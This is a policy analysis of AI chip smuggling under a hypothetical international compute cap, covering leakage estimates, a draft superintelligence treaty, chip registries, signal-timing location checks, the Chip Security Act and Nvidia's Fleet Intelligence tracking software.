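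Rationing chips at the old price and banning resale would make diversion far more profitable, because a server bought for $550,000 would be worth up to $6.6 million on the black market. Approved buyers in Asia were in a similar position in autumn 2026, when servers that cost them about $550,000 had asking prices above $2 million in Shenzhen. Auctioning the chips would remove most of this profit, because buyers would already have paid the market price.

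Fixed national shares would have a similar effect if companies could not trade them across borders. If a server cost $5.5 million in one country and $2.75 million in another, a smuggler moving servers from the second country to the first could lose half of them and still recover the purchase cost.

The reward for hiding chips bought before the cap depends on what happens to owners who declare them. An owner who is allowed to keep a declared server, or sell it at the new price, makes a large profit legally, but one who has to surrender it for the original $550,000 faces the same temptation as a buyer under rationing.

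Unrecorded production has the largest margin, but only for someone who controls an advanced factory. Building one in secret would cost billions of dollars and require machines that few companies make. It would be much cheaper to make extra chips at a lawful factory, or to make chips for a customer who hides the real buyer. One case already raises this concern. CNAS noted in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted in 2019.

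### One cap and three assumptions

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. A hypothetical cap of 2.2 million H100e a year, a tenth of that stock, would allow about 110,000 B300 servers a year.

If smugglers delivered as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, leakage would be 480,000 H100e, or 22% of the cap. If they instead took a constant 3% of production, leakage would be 66,000 H100e, about a seventh as much, even though both figures start from the same estimates.

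The reason is the size of the lawful supply. In 2025 smugglers took their chips from a supply of many millions of H100e. A constant flow would mean that they could get just as many chips after that supply had shrunk to a fraction of its size, while a constant share would mean that their deliveries shrank in proportion.

Both figures are uncertain even before accounting for the effect of a cap. The 90% range for smuggling in 2025, 189,000 to 1.289 million H100e, is 9% to 59% of the cap. The 3% is a share of all chips in use, not of a year's production. If half of those chips were made in 2025, smugglers took 4.4% of that year's production, and the same share of the cap would be 96,000 H100e.

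The flow might also rise with the price, by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which smugglers increase deliveries when the price rises by 1%. Nobody has measured this elasticity for chips, so the table uses values of 0.5 and 1, starting from each of the flows above.

| Flow before the price rise | Supply elasticity | Price doubles | Price rises fivefold | Price rises tenfold |
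|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 H100e | 0.5 | 4% of the cap | 7% | 9% |
| 66,000 H100e | 1 | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| 480,000 H100e | 0.5 | 31% | 49% | 69% |
| 480,000 H100e | 1 | 44% | 109% | 218% |

Smugglers cannot divert more than 100% of the chips that a cap allows, so the two highest results would require hidden old chips or secret factories. Lawful owners would notice the missing servers long before diversion reached 100%. An elasticity that holds for a small price change therefore cannot hold for a tenfold one.

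### Which assumption the evidence favours

Evidence on demand supports the prediction of a constant flow of smuggled chips. European companies barely reduced their use of refrigerants when prices rose about ninefold, and American methamphetamine producers found new ingredients within months of losing their suppliers. If buyers of AI chips are as determined, smugglers will look for other sources when one closes. They would have fewer alternatives, though, because the B300 has only one manufacturer.

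The chip trade itself better supports a constant share. Smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025 even though its price fell by almost half, so the growth came from easier supply rather than higher prices.

Illegal trade in refrigerants in Europe also fits a constant share, but a much larger one. Estimates of illegal gas in 2018 ranged from 16% to 42% of the quota. The quota has since fallen by more than half, but a campaign group's later estimate is similar, at 20% to 30% of legal trade. These estimates use different methods, so the match may be a coincidence.

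The 3% figure is probably too low for a cap, because it applies to a market in which most of the world could buy chips lawfully and smugglers mainly served one country. Under a cap, companies everywhere would be short of chips. The refrigerant shares would correspond to 350,000 to 920,000 H100e a year, a range that includes the constant-flow figure. The chip cap would also be a deeper cut than Europe's cap on refrigerants. If the world made 11 million H100e in 2025, a cap of 2.2 million would reduce production by 80%, whereas Europe's 2018 refrigerant limit was 37% below average past use.

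Studies of tariffs and quotas support the idea that smuggling increases as the price rises. Chinese importers evaded more tax on products with higher tax rates, and Indonesian coffee smuggling probably rose sharply after an export quota widened the price gap. This pattern may not apply as simply to chips, because in the 2026 market the measures that raised the price also made it harder for smugglers to buy servers, and a cap would do the same.

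A high price increases smuggling only if smugglers can find chips to buy, so the most reasonable starting point for estimating leakage of newly made chips is a share of permitted production. The estimate should be much higher if the authorities ration chips below the market price. Old chips need a separate estimate because a cap on production does not reduce their number.

### Reasons to expect more leakage

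The existing stock equals ten years of production under the hypothetical cap. If owners hid 1% of it, they would have 220,000 H100e, or 10% of a year's permitted production. The 660,000 H100e already smuggled into China equal 30% of a year's permitted production, and their owners have practice at keeping them out of official records. Hidden chips would wear out slowly. If a tenth of them failed each year, 130,000 of the 220,000 would still work after five years.

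Such chips can be housed in inconspicuous buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and many existing sites have that much power. Forty-four such sites could hold 220,000 H100s. The computing that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years at that rate, a site with the same computing power would need only 1.5 megawatts.

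Higher prices would leave more money for bribes. If rationing raised the price tenfold, a seller could give an inspector $1 million to ignore one missing server and keep $5 million. Enforcement agencies already have fewer resources than the people they pursue. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in three cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

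A government that wanted hidden chips would be harder to stop than a commercial smuggler. It could pay for lost shipments, order customs officers to let chips through and put a data centre on a military base. Its motive would also be stronger than today, because the same number of chips would give it a greater advantage over rivals who obeyed the cap. A secret supply of 500,000 H100e is about 2% of the current world stock but would equal 23% of a year's production under the cap.

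### Reasons to expect less

Inspectors would have far fewer servers to follow under the cap, which allows about 110,000 servers with B300s. If the world made 11 million H100e of chips in 2025, those chips filled between 550,000 servers (at 20 H100e each) and 1.4 million (at 8 each). Because a handful of companies make the chips, inspectors could count them at the factory and follow each one from there.

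A smaller trade could also do without most intermediaries. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that every sale between a chip's designer and its user is an opportunity to divert it. Every diversion case Epoch AI collected involved intermediaries. With 110,000 servers a year, an authority could require manufacturers to deliver directly to an approved site and watch the installation.

If China joined the agreement, dealers in Shenzhen could no longer advertise smuggled servers openly. Buyers would find it harder to find sellers, and investigators could search data centres that American officials cannot enter today. These effects depend on China enforcing the cap against its own companies. European customs services enforce a common refrigerant quota, but smugglers have still found countries with weaker checks.

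A company that diverts servers today can often order more, whereas under a cap each replacement would count against someone's allowance. The authority could refuse to release new servers until the buyer showed that it still had the old ones, switched on and with matching serial numbers. A company would then risk all its future supply each time it sold a server illegally.

High prices would also make informants more valuable. CNAS recommends rewarding people who report export violations, modelled on a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties. If the fine for diverting a server equalled a lawful price of $5.5 million, the reward would be between $550,000 and $1.65 million, which a warehouse worker or driver might prefer to a share of a bribe.

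### What treaty proposals say about smuggling

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The treaty limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model and does not set an annual number of chips. But the coalition could enforce this limit only if it knew where the chips were, so smuggling would threaten the treaty in the same way.

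The draft bans concentrations of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, so even one B300 server, at about 20 H100e, would exceed the limit. New chips would be tracked from the factory, which is practical because the supply chain is concentrated. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment.

To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary system because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject the argument that old chips will soon be a negligible share of the total, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

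A calculation shows why the number matters so much for this purpose. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 running at half its top speed for 8-bit numbers performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the time needed to reach the limit is

seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of H100s × 10^15)

| H100s working together | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 2 years |
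| 5,000 | about 2.3 days |
| 66,000 | about 4 hours |

At a 3% leakage share, a single owner who gathered one year's leaked chips could complete a prohibited training run in an afternoon, while none of the buyers could do so quickly if the chips were spread among thousands of them. A 3% leak might therefore be an excellent result for a refrigerant quota but a failure for this treaty if one owner gathered the chips.

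Better training methods would make small leaks more serious. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years, two H100s could do training that needed at least 16 at the start. This is one reason the draft would also restrict research.

The draft leaves existing chips in use as a compromise between safety and political feasibility. Destroying them and closing the chip factories would remove the problem of old stock, and a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The main threats the draft names are countries outside the agreement and secret state projects in member countries, and it concedes that it is hard to predict whether its safeguards would succeed.

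*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends following chips from production through each resale instead of searching for data centres. Developers can split a training run between distant sites, so an inspector who looked only for very large buildings could miss the run.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would link each serial number to an owner and a location. In 2025 CNAS proposed that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner, which would create something close to a registry for chips abroad. With a registry, investigators who doubted that Megaspeed still had all its chips could have checked them one by one. Under a cap, comparing the registry with the factories' output would reveal any chip that left a factory without an entry.

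Location checks would test whether a chip is at its registered location. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and its owner can add to that delay but not reduce it.

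*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise works, compared this method with inspections by post or video, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Only signal timing and physical inspections met its standards for security and accuracy. Feldgoise and two colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. They recommend using both, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. They also recommend that one organisation know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed hands several times.

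The report also warns of "significant shortcomings", and Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter. A chip disconnected from the internet doesn't respond to them. A missing response could be a useful lead, but lawful chips also go offline when they are in storage or under repair.

Forged answers are another problem. A chip proves its identity with a secret key, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, points out that someone with physical access might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a server in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

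Cost should not be a serious obstacle to location verification. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and says it would work better alongside a central registry. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. Either amount is likely to be small compared with the value of the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. It argues that even an imperfect check would give investigators an earlier warning.

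Today's rules only require knowing which country a chip is in, but a cap would require locating it much more precisely. An error of one millisecond corresponds to 100 kilometres, so signal timing could not distinguish a registered data centre from a secret one across town. Signal timing would also miss chips that were never registered, and the owner of a smuggled server can refuse the firmware update. For old stock and unrecorded production, authorities would still have to rely on inspections, informants and factory audits.

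### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress has considered requiring location checks on controlled chips since May 2025. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require them. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and a choice of methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

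Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits on a predictable schedule give a company time to move its chips. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism fits the Supermicro case, in which the defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers before inspectors came. Representative Huizenga's (2026) June amendment to the annual defence bill would begin with a study of possible methods, which could further delay any requirement.

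Industry has given mixed signals about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

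In mid-November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two other chip measures for the defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Beijing had denounced all three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China might accept tracking more readily under a treaty that also applied to American companies, but it would be very unlikely to accept a system that Washington alone controlled.

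Nvidia has meanwhile started to require checks of its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026), using server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

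The Fleet Intelligence software monitored just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement, or roughly 1% of the world's stock. That stock has the computing power of 22 million H100s, which would be about 9 million chips if all of them were as fast as a B300, and more if they were slower. The new requirement will raise the monitored share, but it does not apply to every kind of buyer.

The software could still help Nvidia discover diversions sooner. If Nvidia compares the serial numbers of the hardware it has shipped with those the software reports from customers' sites, a server that goes straight from a port to China will show up as missing within weeks.

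None of these checks would stop a smuggled chip from working. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, states that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. Nvidia also opposes kill switches. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chips could connect. If smugglers could not get around this check, their servers would be worth little to buyers, and they would no longer profit from the price rise under a cap.
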